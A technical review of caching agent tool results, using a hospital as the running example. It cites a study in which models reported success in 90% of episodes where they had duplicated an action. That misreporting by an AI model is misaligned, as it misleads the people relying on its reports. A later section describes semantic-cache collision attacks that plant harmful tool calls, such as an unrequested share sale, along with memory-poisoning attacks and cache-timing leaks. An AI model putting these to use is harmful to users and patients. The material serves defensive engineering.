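The language model that Zhai and colleagues tested mislabelled the type of one request in 50, which is too high an error rate for drug orders. Tool makers can supply labels themselves, for example through MCP's optional hints, one of which marks a tool as read-only. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), software should assume that a tool without hints makes changes, and should not trust hints from an untrusted server. Such a server could mark a tool as read-only even if it can delete files.

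Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% had none. A single publisher, which had filled in every hint, accounted for 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, 47% had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. A cache that followed the cautious default would therefore store no results from roughly half of all tools.

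A hospital agent needs few enough tools that a developer can check each one and list those that are safe to cache. All other tools then run every time they are called. The developer should split any tool that can both read and send into two tools, because an MCP hint applies to the whole tool.

Another hint, "idempotent", means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, so a retry is safe. This doesn't make it safe to skip the call. Suppose an agent sets an infusion pump to 5 millilitres an hour, a nurse raises it to 8, and the agent sets it to 5 again. The command is idempotent, but answering the second call from the cache would leave the pump at 8.

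A repeated action should get a stored reply only when it is a retry of the same intended action. If an order times out, the agent cannot tell whether it went through, and trying again could create a second order. Some services therefore accept an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to one intended action and reuses if it retries. The service carries out the action at most once per key and returns the original outcome for any repeat. Monday's and Tuesday's potassium orders would have different keys even though their arguments are identical, while a retry of Monday's order would keep Monday's key.

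Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services with faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. When the reply was lost but the models could check at once whether the action had happened, leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Offering idempotency keys for every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The models reported success in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate.

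If a service offers no such keys, the agent has to check whether the first call succeeded before it retries, and that check must bypass the cache. A list of orders saved a minute before the timeout would not include the new order even if it had gone through, so the agent would place it again.

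## Deciding how long a stored result may be used

A matching cache key shows that an agent is repeating an earlier request, but the right answer may have changed since the cache stored the result. Developers can limit this risk with three methods that web caches also use. They can let each result expire after a fixed time, have the cache check with the source before reusing a result, or send the cache a signal when the data change.

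### A fixed time to live

A time to live requires almost nothing from the source. In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) give this as a main reason the method has been popular for over two decades.

To set a stored result's time to live, the developer has to guess how quickly the data change. AWS's guidance for agent developers, *Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, suggests minutes for weather data and hours or days for static reference material. The cache serves stale results if the time to live is too long, but shortening it too much eliminates the savings. For data in constant demand, cutting it from an hour to a minute means up to 60 times as many fetches.

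A stored result's age also has to include the time it spent in every earlier cache. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), the web standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, measures a response's age from when the original server generated it or last confirmed it. Suppose a hospital gateway has held a creatinine value for 50 minutes when the agent's own cache receives it. Under the web rules, a one-hour limit would let the agent use the value for another ten minutes. If the agent's cache started a new hour on receipt, it could serve a value that was almost 1 hour and 50 minutes old.

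When a server sets no limit on how long a response may be reused, a web cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the content last changed. This suits web pages, because a page that has not changed for months will probably not change today. It suits laboratory results less well, because a long gap since a patient's last test may mean that the next one is due. A result from ten days ago would still get a limit of one day.

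### Checking with the source

The second method is validation, in which the cache checks with the source whether a stored result still holds. On the web, a server can attach a label called an entity tag to each version of a response. Once the stored response expires, the cache sends the tag with its next request. If the tag still matches, the server returns "304 Not Modified" without sending the content again, and the cache reuses its copy. Otherwise the server sends the new version. A server can also require this check before every reuse.

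A laboratory system could support the same check by numbering each version of a patient's results. If the cache held version 8 and the laboratory had since filed version 9, the check would reveal the change.

Every check still requires a request to the source, so validation saves little on a single laboratory value. It saves more on a large scan or a slow calculation, as long as the source can compare versions without repeating the work. For a search across a whole ward, the source may have to run the search again to find out whether the answer has changed. Many tools provide no version label, and a label may not cover everything that affects the result. For example, a version number for the laboratory data would stay the same if the hospital corrected the formula that a tool applies to them.

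When the source is unreachable, a web cache may serve an expired response by default. The server can forbid this with the `must-revalidate` instruction, which makes the cache return an error instead. Fielding and colleagues reserve this instruction for cases where skipping the check with the source could cause incorrect operation, such as "a silently unexecuted financial transaction". A drug dose based on an old laboratory value is a similar case.

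### Signals that the data have changed

With invalidation, the cache can keep serving a result until something changes. The simplest version reacts to writes that pass through the cache. When a web cache forwards a request that successfully changes or deletes something, it must invalidate its stored copy of the same address. According to the web standard, this affects only the caches that the request travels through. If a nurse records a new weight on a tablet that connects by another route, the agent's cache keeps the old weight.

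A notice from the source can cover such changes, and it can take less work than a short time to live because the cache fetches data again only after a change. Mao and colleagues calculate the work required for data with nine reads to every write, where the cache may lag behind by at most a tenth of the average gap between requests. If sending a notice takes as much work as fetching the data again, invalidation by notice takes about a fifth as much work as expiry. The advantage disappears when data change more often than anyone reads them. If a bedside monitor records a heart rate every second and the agent reads it once an hour, notices only add work.

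If an agent relies on change notices to discard stored results, the source has to signal every relevant change, and the software has to work out which results each change affects. If a notice is lost, the old result stays in place with no sign that anything is wrong. Developers can limit how long it stays there by also giving each result a time to live.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) combines the two in its revision of 28 July 2026. Servers must attach two fields to certain results. The first, `ttlMs`, is the number of milliseconds for which the client, meaning the software on the agent's side, may treat the result as fresh. The second, `cacheScope`, states whether the cache may share the result between users. The client applies this test:

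```
fresh while:  now < time received + ttlMs
```

If `ttlMs` is 0, the client may fetch the result again each time it needs it. The client treats a missing value, which should occur only with older servers, as 0. A change notice overrides the time to live. For example, if a server sends its tool list with a five-minute limit, then changes the list after three minutes and notifies the client, the client stops using the stored copy at once. A client may also fetch early if it suspects a change, for example because a tool call fails with an error that the tool does not exist. If a new fetch fails, the client may keep serving the expired result.

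In both MCP and the web standard, a result is "stale" once it expires, whether or not its source has changed, so a "fresh" result can already be wrong.

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind these rules, explains why notices alone were not enough. They need a connection that stays open, which is hard for many clients and servers to support. They also do not indicate how stable the data are, so a client cannot distinguish a list that changes daily from one that changes every second. MCP could not simply adopt web caching, because it also connects programs that do not communicate over the web.

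The two fields provide less than the web standard does. They include no version label, so a client has to fetch a result again to find out whether its stored copy is still valid. They also don't include the result's age, so if a gateway passes on a stored result with its original `ttlMs`, the client counts the full time again, and a five-minute limit can become nearly ten minutes. Neither field lets a server forbid the use of expired results when a new fetch fails.

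The largest gap in MCP's rules on how long an agent may rely on a result is that they don't cover what tool calls return. The rules apply to six operations: discovering what a server supports, listing its tools, prompts, resources or resource templates, and reading a resource. A resource is a piece of data that a server offers at a fixed address. A hospital could publish patient 17's creatinine as a resource with a five-second limit and notices of new results, but the same value from the tool `get_latest_lab` would come with neither.

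Caution is justified because some tool calls are actions, such as drug orders. But developers who cache tool results have to set their own keys, times to live, user permissions and invalidation rules.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* describes how the official Python client applies the rules. The client is stricter than the protocol in some respects. If a new fetch fails, it reports the error and never serves the expired result. It also caps every time to live at 24 hours, even if the server requests a longer one.

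Its handling of notices has several weak points. A notice removes only the stored copy with exactly the same address, so a notice about `patient/17/labs/creatinine` would leave a stored copy of `patient/17/labs` in place. A request made just as a notice arrives can still get the old result. When client and server run inside the same program, the default connection delivers no such notices. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision also removed the ability of clients on a web connection to resume a broken stream and collect missed messages. After losing a connection, a careful client should therefore refetch every result it was relying on notices to keep current.

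McCaffrey considers an excessively long time to live a minimal security risk, because clients can ignore the limit or fetch again when there are signs of a change. This works fairly well for a list of tools, where an outdated entry tends to cause an error, but an outdated laboratory value causes no error that would prompt the client to fetch again.

### Letting a language model write the rules

An agent may have dozens of tools, and writing caching rules for each takes time. *Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives this job to a language model. In its system, ToolCacheAgent, the model reads each tool's name and description and labels the tool as a read or a write. It then divides the reads into three classes. Static results never expire, transient results get an expiry time, and the cache does not store results classed as "none".

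For each write, the model lists the reads whose results the write could change and matches their arguments. For example, `get_order` identifies an order by `id` and `delete_order` by `oid`, so the model writes a rule that links the two. When the agent deletes order 52, the software removes only the stored details of that order.

The researchers tested these rules on 582 recorded tool calls from 115 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. With a cache but no invalidation, 35 calls returned wrong results; adding invalidation reduced this to 6, or 1% of all calls. Only cache hits can be stale, however, so the error rate among hits is higher. The reported counts, which appear to come from the run with invalidation, add up to 175 hits, of which about 3.4% were wrong.

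Five of the six errors were outdated gift-card balances. Cancelling, returning or changing an order can alter the customer's balance, but the tools that do this take an order number and no customer number, so the rules did not connect them to the stored balance. A hospital could have the same problem if its discharge tool took only a bed number and the cache stored the list of active drug orders under a patient number.

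The sixth error occurred in a search for a customer by name and postcode after the customer had changed address. The model had labelled this search static, on the grounds that the customer number linked to a name and postcode does not change. The paper nevertheless reports that the model classified all 15 tools successfully.

The paper suggests showing the model each tool's code, having developers list side effects, or using the reply to a write operation to identify which stored results it affected. These measures could detect more of the agent's own changes but would not detect changes that other people make to a hospital record.

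ToolCacheAgent's largest speedup was 1.69-fold, on the 113 questions that combine lookups with arithmetic. Average time per question fell from 25.4 to 15.0 seconds with the model Llama 3.3. (The paper's text attributes this result to Qwen 2.5, for which the speedup was 1.33-fold.) On questions with few repeated searches, the gain was 1% to 6%. Accuracy did not change in any of these comparisons. In the shop test, caching raised the average time per call from 6.7 to 714 milliseconds, mainly because, according to the paper, cache lookups took far longer than the simulated tools.

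The model can also revise its expiry times during a run, but only in response to the hit rate, the number of evictions and memory use. In one test, three search tools all looked up Wikipedia pages, and the model gave each an expiry time of one hour. Agents rarely repeated searches with one of the tools, so the model cut its expiry time to ten minutes and then to one minute. The other two stayed at one hour, although all three drew on the same encyclopedia. The revised plan averaged 8.99 seconds per request, against 9.42 for a fixed plan and 12.44 without a cache.

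Shortening a time to live cannot make results more outdated, but the model's instructions also suggest lengthening it when the hit rate falls and memory is free, which lets more stale results through. A developer who used this method for patient data would need to set a maximum time to live for each tool based on how fast its data change.

*Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* (2026), a separate project by researchers at Morgan State and Mansoura universities, also describes "dependency-aware invalidation". In this system, each tool declares which data sources it reads and writes. A write removes the stored results of every tool that reads the same source, whatever the arguments. Updating one patient's weight would therefore also discard other patients' results. This is wasteful, but it could have prevented the gift-card errors because it does not depend on matching an order number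 to a customer.

In the published algorithm, a write in one user's session removes individual tool results only from that session, so a colleague's session could keep the old value until it expires. The paper's main test lasted 160 seconds and the shortest time to live was 300 seconds, so no result could expire during the test. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that a 300-second limit keeps results fresh.

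### How many hits will be stale

If a developer knows how often the data change, a short calculation gives the share of hits that will be stale. Suppose that changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate λ (a Poisson process). The probability that nothing has changed by the time a result reaches age t is e^(−λt). If hits are spread evenly over the time to live T, the share that are still correct is the average of this probability from age 0 to age T:

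```
correct share = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(-λt) dt
              = (1 - e^(-λT)) / (λT)

stale share   = 1 - (1 - e^(-λT)) / (λT)
```

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, give the same expression for the share of web page copies that are correct when a program refreshes them at regular intervals. The table shows the stale share for three rates of change.

| Time to live | One change every four days | One change a day | Four changes a day |
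|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| 24 hours | 12% | 37% | 75% |

For short periods, the stale share is roughly λT/2, or half the number of changes expected within the time to live.

*Learning Runtime Parameters in Computer Systems with Delayed Experience Injection* (2016) uses a baseline that sets the time to live of stored database queries to the average time until the next change. This makes λT equal to 1, so 37% of hits would be stale unless something else removed the outdated entries.

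Results that combine many records go out of date faster. If a ward has 20 patients and each patient's record changes once a day, a list covering all of them changes 20 times a day. With a one-hour time to live, 32% of hits on that list would be stale.

A developer can estimate λ by having the software compare each expired result with the new one when the tool runs again. If about 4% of results have changed after an hour, the data change roughly once a day.

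### Why clinical data break the assumptions

Using data from 270 sites over more than four months, Cho and Garcia-Molina found that a model of random changes at a fixed rate described real web pages well. Other data can follow different patterns. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, by Li, Cline and Loguinov, analyses staleness without assuming that updates arrive at random. Assuming random changes in clinical data requires caution because doctors repeat tests when a patient's condition is changing.

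Suppose a patient has ten creatinine results in ten days, eight of them during two days when her kidneys are failing. At the average rate of one result a day, the formula gives 37% stale hits with a 24-hour time to live. But 75% of hits would be stale on the two unstable days, when the rate is four a day, compared with 12% on the other eight days, when it is one every four days.

If the agent made the same number of calls every day, about 24% of all hits would be stale, fewer than the formula predicts. But staff are likely to use the agent most when the patient is unstable. If 80% of its calls fell on those two days, about 63% of hits would be stale. The errors would also be concentrated when a wrong dose could do the most harm.

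The assumptions also fail when data change on a regular schedule. If the laboratory files exactly one result every morning and the agent first asks at a random time of day, a 24-hour time to live makes 50% of hits stale, compared with 37% for random changes. A developer who knows the schedule can reduce stale hits by setting stored results to expire when the next laboratory result is due.

Cache hits may also be spread unevenly over the time a result is stored. The formula overstates the problem if an agent repeats a call within minutes, because the stored result is still recent. It understates the problem if the agent tends to repeat a call because something has happened to the patient.

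### When reuse is worth the risk

The stale share becomes useful for a decision once the developer compares costs. Reuse pays only under this condition:

```
saving per hit > stale share × average loss per stale hit
```

*Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* uses prices of 0.1 to 0.5 cents per call for external services. If a call costs half a cent and the data change once a day, a one-hour time to live makes 2.05% of hits stale. Reuse then loses money once the average stale hit costs more than about 24 cents (0.5 / 0.0205). With a 24-hour time to live, that threshold falls to 1.4 cents.

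The saving should include time as well as fees. If each cache hit also prevents a two-second wait for a clinician whose time costs $72 an hour, it saves another 4 cents, and the one-hour threshold rises to about $2.20.

These thresholds compare a whole cache with no cache, so a cache can pass even if its time to live is too long. In the one-hour example, a hit in the last minute has about a 4% chance of being stale, twice the average. If a stale hit costs 20 cents, the cache saves money overall, but every hit on a result older than about 36 minutes loses money on average. The developer should therefore choose a shorter limit.

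The loss may also depend on how long a result has been out of date. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) uses a model in which the loss from a missed change grows as the change ages. If the loss grows in proportion to age, the optimal refresh interval is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the rate of change, so data that change four times as often need refreshing only twice as often. This may suit a news page, where an hour's delay is worse than a minute's, but not a laboratory correction, because a dose calculated from the old result can be as wrong one minute after the correction as an hour after it.

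Most stale laboratory values would probably do no harm, because the new value is close to the old one or leads to the same decision. But rare errors can account for most of the average loss. Suppose one stale creatinine value in 1,000 leads to a dosing error that costs $20,000. The average loss is then $20 per stale hit, so reuse that saves half a cent per hit is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.025% of hits are stale. If the value changes once a day, the time to live can be at most about 43 seconds, and if it changes four times a day, about 11 seconds.

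Few calls would repeat within such a short time, so the cache would save almost nothing. A developer should instead run the laboratory query every time, or validate the stored value before each use if the laboratory system supports that. A longer time to live is easier to justify for a drug reference page that changes twice a year, though a finding derived from that page needs its own expiry rule.

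## Caches matched by similarity or shared between users: wrong answers, attacks and leaks

A semantic cache treats two requests as the same if they are similar enough, so it can return a result that answers a different question. A time to live does not prevent this, because it only limits how old a stored result can be. When users share a cache, one may also be able to plant an answer for another or find out what the other asked.

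### How a semantic cache finds a match

A semantic cache relies on an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cache stores each request with its vector and answer, and handles a new request like this:

```
v       = embed(request)
nearest = stored entry whose vector is most similar to v
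if similarity(v, nearest.vector) >= threshold:
    return nearest.answer                  # hit
answer = run the tool or model             # miss
store (request, v, answer)
return answer
```

Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source cache GPTCache has a default threshold of 0.7 and that Amazon and Microsoft offer semantic caching in their cloud services.

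Matching requests by similarity can produce more cache hits than exact matching, because differently worded requests such as "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?" and "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for adults?" need the same answer.

### Wrong hits without an attacker

Suppose a doctor asks for the latest creatinine value of patient 17, and the cache stores the answer. Another doctor then asks the same question about patient 71. The requests differ only in a number, so their vectors may be close enough for a cache hit, which would give the second doctor patient 17's value. A short time to live or a change notice would not reliably prevent this, because patient 17's result may still be current.

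Merchant, Bhure and colleagues measured a similar problem in an agent for industrial equipment (*Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, 2026). Questions about a sensor on Chiller 6 and the same sensor on Chiller 9 got similar vectors but needed different answers. Their cache never stored answers about live readings, and a second model judged whether each candidate match suited the new question. Even with these safeguards, 9 of the 36 hits in a test of 80 questions were wrong, mostly because the machine or sensor name had changed.

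Drug names carry the same risk. *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018) reports that a program for finding misspelled drug names confused the sedatives oxazepam and diazepam, which differ by two letters, because their vectors were also close. An agent that asks for the maximum dose of one could therefore get the cached answer for the other. Negation is also a problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" in three embedding models. All three exceed GPTCache's default threshold.

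Raising the similarity threshold can remove many cache hits while only slightly reducing the share that are wrong. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026), "check email" and "send email" have a similarity score of 0.91, while two wordings of the same request can score only 0.65, so no threshold can accept the second pair and reject the first. When Basu raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 on a set of 1,193 requests to personal assistants, the hit rate fell from 16.9% to 5.6%, but the share of hits that were wrong fell from about 17% to 15%.

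*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports larger tests, on 60,000 chat questions and 150,000 search queries. It gives wrong answers as a share of all requests. Dividing that share by the hit rate gives the share of hits that are wrong, which is what matters to someone who receives a cached answer.

| Requests | Threshold | Hit rate | Wrong answers, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of hits |
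|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat questions | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat questions | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat questions | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

For chat questions, raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits but did not make them more reliable. The true error rates are probably lower than the measured ones, because a human check found that the datasets' labels were often unreliable for very similar requests.

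Another model can instead check doubtful matches before the cache serves them. Xin and Abouelseoud calculate that a perfect checker would raise the hit rate by 21 to 28 percentage points without increasing errors. A small ready-made model added at most 3 points on chat questions and did worse than a plain threshold on search queries. Training the model on examples from the same traffic raised the best gains to about 7 points for chat and 2 for search. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, a delay that matters only for fast tools. Training made results worse on customer-support traffic that spanned several years, because the share of matches that were correct changed over time.

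### A lower bound on wrong hits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues show that a high hit rate can guarantee errors, however good the embedding model is:

```
wrong share of hits >= 1 - P(reuse would be correct) / (hit rate)
```

Suppose reusing a stored answer would be correct for 50% of requests, but the cache reports a hit for 60%. Out of 100 requests, at most 50 of the 60 hits can be correct, so at least 10, or one in six, are wrong. The formula gives the same result: 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 1/6.

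The bound gives only the minimum number of wrong hits. If the hit rate is below 50% in this example, the formula gives zero or less, so there may be no wrong hits or many. In the test by Merchant and colleagues, 60% of the questions had a reusable answer and the hit rate was 45%, so every hit could have been correct. But a quarter of the hits were wrong, because the cache missed many questions it could have answered and matched others it should have rejected.

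A developer can use the bound to tell when a hit rate is too high. If a sample of a hospital agent's requests shows that a stored answer would be right for 30% of them, a semantic cache with a 40% hit rate must return a wrong answer in at least a quarter of its hits.

### Similar requests and resistance to collisions

Exact-match caches compare requests by their fingerprints, which a hash function produces. With a good cryptographic hash, changing one character of a request changes its fingerprint completely (the avalanche effect), and it is extremely hard to find two different requests with the same fingerprint (a collision).

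A semantic cache, by contrast, needs different wordings of one question to get similar vectors, or it gains nothing over exact matching. But requests with different meanings can then also match. A stricter similarity threshold reduces these false matches but also loses correct hits.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to lost information. An embedding model compresses a request into a fixed-size vector, and a detail that changes the right answer may barely affect that vector. If the vector does not preserve the difference between patients 17 and 71, no method of comparing vectors can recover it, and the cache would have to go back to the original text.

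### Deliberate collisions

The lower bound counts only ordinary mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker can cause a particular one. They assume the attacker shares a cache with the victim and can send requests and read and time the replies, but cannot edit the cache or see inside the embedding model. The attacker tries to get the system to store a harmful answer that the cache will later return to someone who asks an unrelated, innocent question.

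The researchers tried this with 50 questions sampled from a public dataset. The questions retrieved the planted entries about 86% of the time, averaged over two types of cache. About 82% of replies showed the harmful behaviour, compared with none without the attack. On the Amazon and Microsoft services, hit rates ranged from 78% to 88%. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the results were similar on several systems, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The main tests used a threshold of 0.8, and the attack's success rate fell gradually as the researchers raised the threshold to 0.9.

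In the agent experiment, the cache stored tool calls with their results, and the attack produced a hit in 90.6% of cases. The agent's rate of choosing the correct tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its rate of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper's formulas define 8.7% and 3.2% as the attacker's success rates, but the results only fit if these are the agent's rates.) All the tests planted the same harmful command, so they do not show that every tool call is equally easy to plant.

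In another demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news. Normally the agent gave cautious advice and made no trades. After the attack, the cache returned a stored reply that included an order to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent placed the order from the user's account. The model never processed the user's question, so it could not refuse.

A hospital would expose itself to this kind of attack if, for example, a public patient portal shared a cache with the agent that staff use.

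Zhang, Liu and colleagues considered three defences:

- **A secret text added to every request before embedding.** This makes it harder to predict what will match. It cut the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, leaving it above 60%.
- **A filter for unnatural text.** A small language model scores each new request, and the cache does not store those that look abnormal. The researchers compare the scores of attack text and normal questions but report no blocking rate. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warn that fluent attack text can pass such filters.
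- **A separate cache for each user.** This stops one user's entry from reaching another. It also prevents legitimate sharing, which means fewer hits, higher costs and duplicate entries. The researchers did not measure the loss.

### False content in an agent's memory

An attacker can also plant false content in an agent's memory. This content enters the prompt alongside other text and the model may ignore it, whereas an attacker's colliding entry in a semantic cache replaces the answer to a request.

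In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced this process in five memory systems. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task ran in a new session, and only memory carried over. The attacker could add text to one tool result and had no further access. The researchers recorded separately whether the text entered memory, whether a later session retrieved it and whether the agent acted on it. They excluded the session where the attack occurred, so any effect they measured had to come through memory.

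In sequences that stayed within one type of task, a basic attack influenced at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. An attack tailored to the system did so in 30% to 71%. Storage alone did not reliably predict harm. Four systems stored some version of the basic attack in at least 97% of runs, but when a later session retrieved the planted text, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time.

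The attack was weaker when memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. It then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in one system. But in the worst-affected system, 45% of runs still included at least one harmful action, because each run gave the planted text many chances to take effect.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a similar effect in an agent for patient records whose memory all staff shared. The planted entry was an instruction to use another patient's number in place of the one requested. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory was otherwise empty and about 7% of the time when it held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient. The test covered only one pair of patients, and the models are now old. A hospital could not rely on genuine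 entries for protection in any case, because a newly admitted patient has none.

### What a shared cache can reveal

A cache can leak information even when every answer is correct, because a hit is faster than a miss. Suppose staff on a small ward share a cached drug reference. A porter with access looks up an HIV drug and gets an instant answer, which suggests that somebody else looked it up recently. That lookup could reveal a patient's diagnosis, even though the reference page is public.

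Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 model providers for this kind of leak in September and October 2024. Prompt caches save work when two prompts begin the same way. One account sent a long prompt of random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. If the second prompt consistently got a faster reply than entirely new prompts, the provider was sharing its cache between the accounts.

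The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared at least one cache among all customers. They reported this to the providers in October of that year and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its affected embedding service. Its chat model and Anthropic's already shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had stated.

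The practical danger was limited because an attacker could test a guess about what someone else had sent, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts. Each guess is also cached, so a repeat of the same test may be fast only because of the first attempt. A tool-result cache could be easier to exploit, because its requests are short and predictable and a hit can save whole seconds.

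A more direct leak occurs when the cache gives one user a result that only another user is allowed to see. The Model Context Protocol's `cacheScope` label does not prevent this by itself. According to the protocol, software may share a result marked "public" with anyone, even if it came from a server that requires a login, so a wrong label can expose private data.

Information can also leak between patients when software reuses a cached result for a new purpose. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes an example from research on conversations between doctors and families. The researchers wanted to test a model on each of 19 patients after training it on an earlier model's saved predictions for the others. The prompt behind each prediction had left out that patient's own examples, so the predictions were valid for their original purpose. But for three of the 19 test patients, the prompts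 behind other patients' predictions had included the test patient's labelled examples, so training on those predictions leaked information about the test patient.

### What protection costs in hits

Storing each patient's data separately removes almost no correct hits, because one patient's creatinine value is never the right answer for another. But separate storage is not enough if the software can file an entry under the wrong patient. *MedBeads* (2026), a design for clinical records, recommends that software determine the expected patient for each new item, quarantine any mismatch and reject links that lead outside the requested patient's data.

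Giving each user a separate cache loses hits only when different people make the same request. If ten doctors each look up the same guideline once, a shared cache gives nine hits and separate caches give none. A hospital could share public guidelines and keep patient data separate. That would preserve most of the useful sharing, but the guidelines would still need protection from collisions, and timing could still reveal which ones staff had consulted. Delaying hits until they take as long as misses would prevent the timing leak and still save tool fees, but staff would wait as long as they would without a cache.

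Exact keys prevent false matches by similarity and usually lose few hits on high-stakes calls, because a call such as `get_latest_lab` already has separate fields for the patient and test. As a compromise, a cache can use such fields to require an exact match on the patient, drug and date, and use similarity only for free text. *SpecBox* (2026) requires an exact match only on the tool, then compares the normalised calls by similarity. This would keep "read" apart from "send" but might still confuse patients 17 and 71.

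Basu proposes a cache key made only from the action and its target, so that "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" match. This works for storing plans, because the software fills in the sender each time it runs one. A cache that stored results under the same kind of key could give Bob's email to someone who asked for Alice's.

Some semantic caches let the developer set a maximum error rate. When Xin and Abouelseoud tested one such method with limits from 1% to 7%, its error rate stayed within each limit, but its hit rate never exceeded 3.6%. Each entry had to collect several observations of its own before the cache could use it. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports that a cache that set its threshold from early traffic exceeded the permitted error rate when the traffic changed.

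Integrity checks on stored entries lose fewer hits. Zhang, Yao and colleagues test whether deleting part of a stored request makes it more similar to the new one, and whether the deleted part influenced the stored answer. If both are true, the cache rejects the match and runs the model again. The check blocked 82% to 98% of planted entries, depending on the type of attack, and rejected 5% of valid hits. It added at most 0.11 milliseconds per hit, because the cache prepares the shortened versions in advance. It would probably not catch a mix-up between patients 17 and 71, because both requests are genuine and have no extra text to delete.

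## Whether language models notice that a result is out of date

In most of the designs described so far, software decides whether to reuse a result. A developer can also leave the decision to the model, for example by giving it a way to bypass the cache. Suppose a hospital agent reads a creatinine value of 1.4 on Monday and has to choose a dose on Thursday. It may not take into account that three days have passed, or that creatinine can change in that time. It may read a note about the patient's failing kidneys without connecting it to the stored 1.4. Or it may retrieve Thursday's value of 2.1 and still base the dose on 1.4. Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the others.

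### Judging how much time has passed

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models call a tool again when people think they should. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from looking up tax rules to monitoring vital signs in intensive care. In each conversation, the agent has already called a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still up to date.

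Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in the time before the last question. The gaps depend on how fast the data change. For a stock price they average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours, and for a tax rule 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions for which the judgements clearly favoured one choice.

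They scored the models with a balanced measure:

```
score = 1/2 × (share of needed calls that the model made
             + share of unneeded calls that it avoided)
```

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, because it makes every needed call but avoids none of the unneeded ones. A model that never calls the tool also scores 50%, and a model that chooses at random scores 50% on average. A score of 65% could mean that a model made 80% of the needed calls and avoided half of the unneeded ones.

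The 18 models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical, so low scores were inevitable, and the best was just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not the call was needed. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed.

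The models often seemed to ignore time altogether. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, they included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Stating the elapsed time in the prompt did not improve most scores, and the few gains were only 1 to 4 points, so subtracting one time from another was not the main difficulty.

A general reminder that the environment might have changed had little or no effect. Example rules about when to call a tool helped o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 50 scenarios using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. All five then agreed with people far more often on the other 26 scenarios, which included the intensive-care monitor.

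These scores measure agreement with students and paid online workers, not whether the data had changed. A kidney specialist might want a new creatinine value sooner than they would. TicToc also evaluates an agent when it answers, whereas *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) evaluates a decision when someone carries it out. A dose the agent correctly chose at 9:00 may be wrong by the time a nurse gives it at 11:00.

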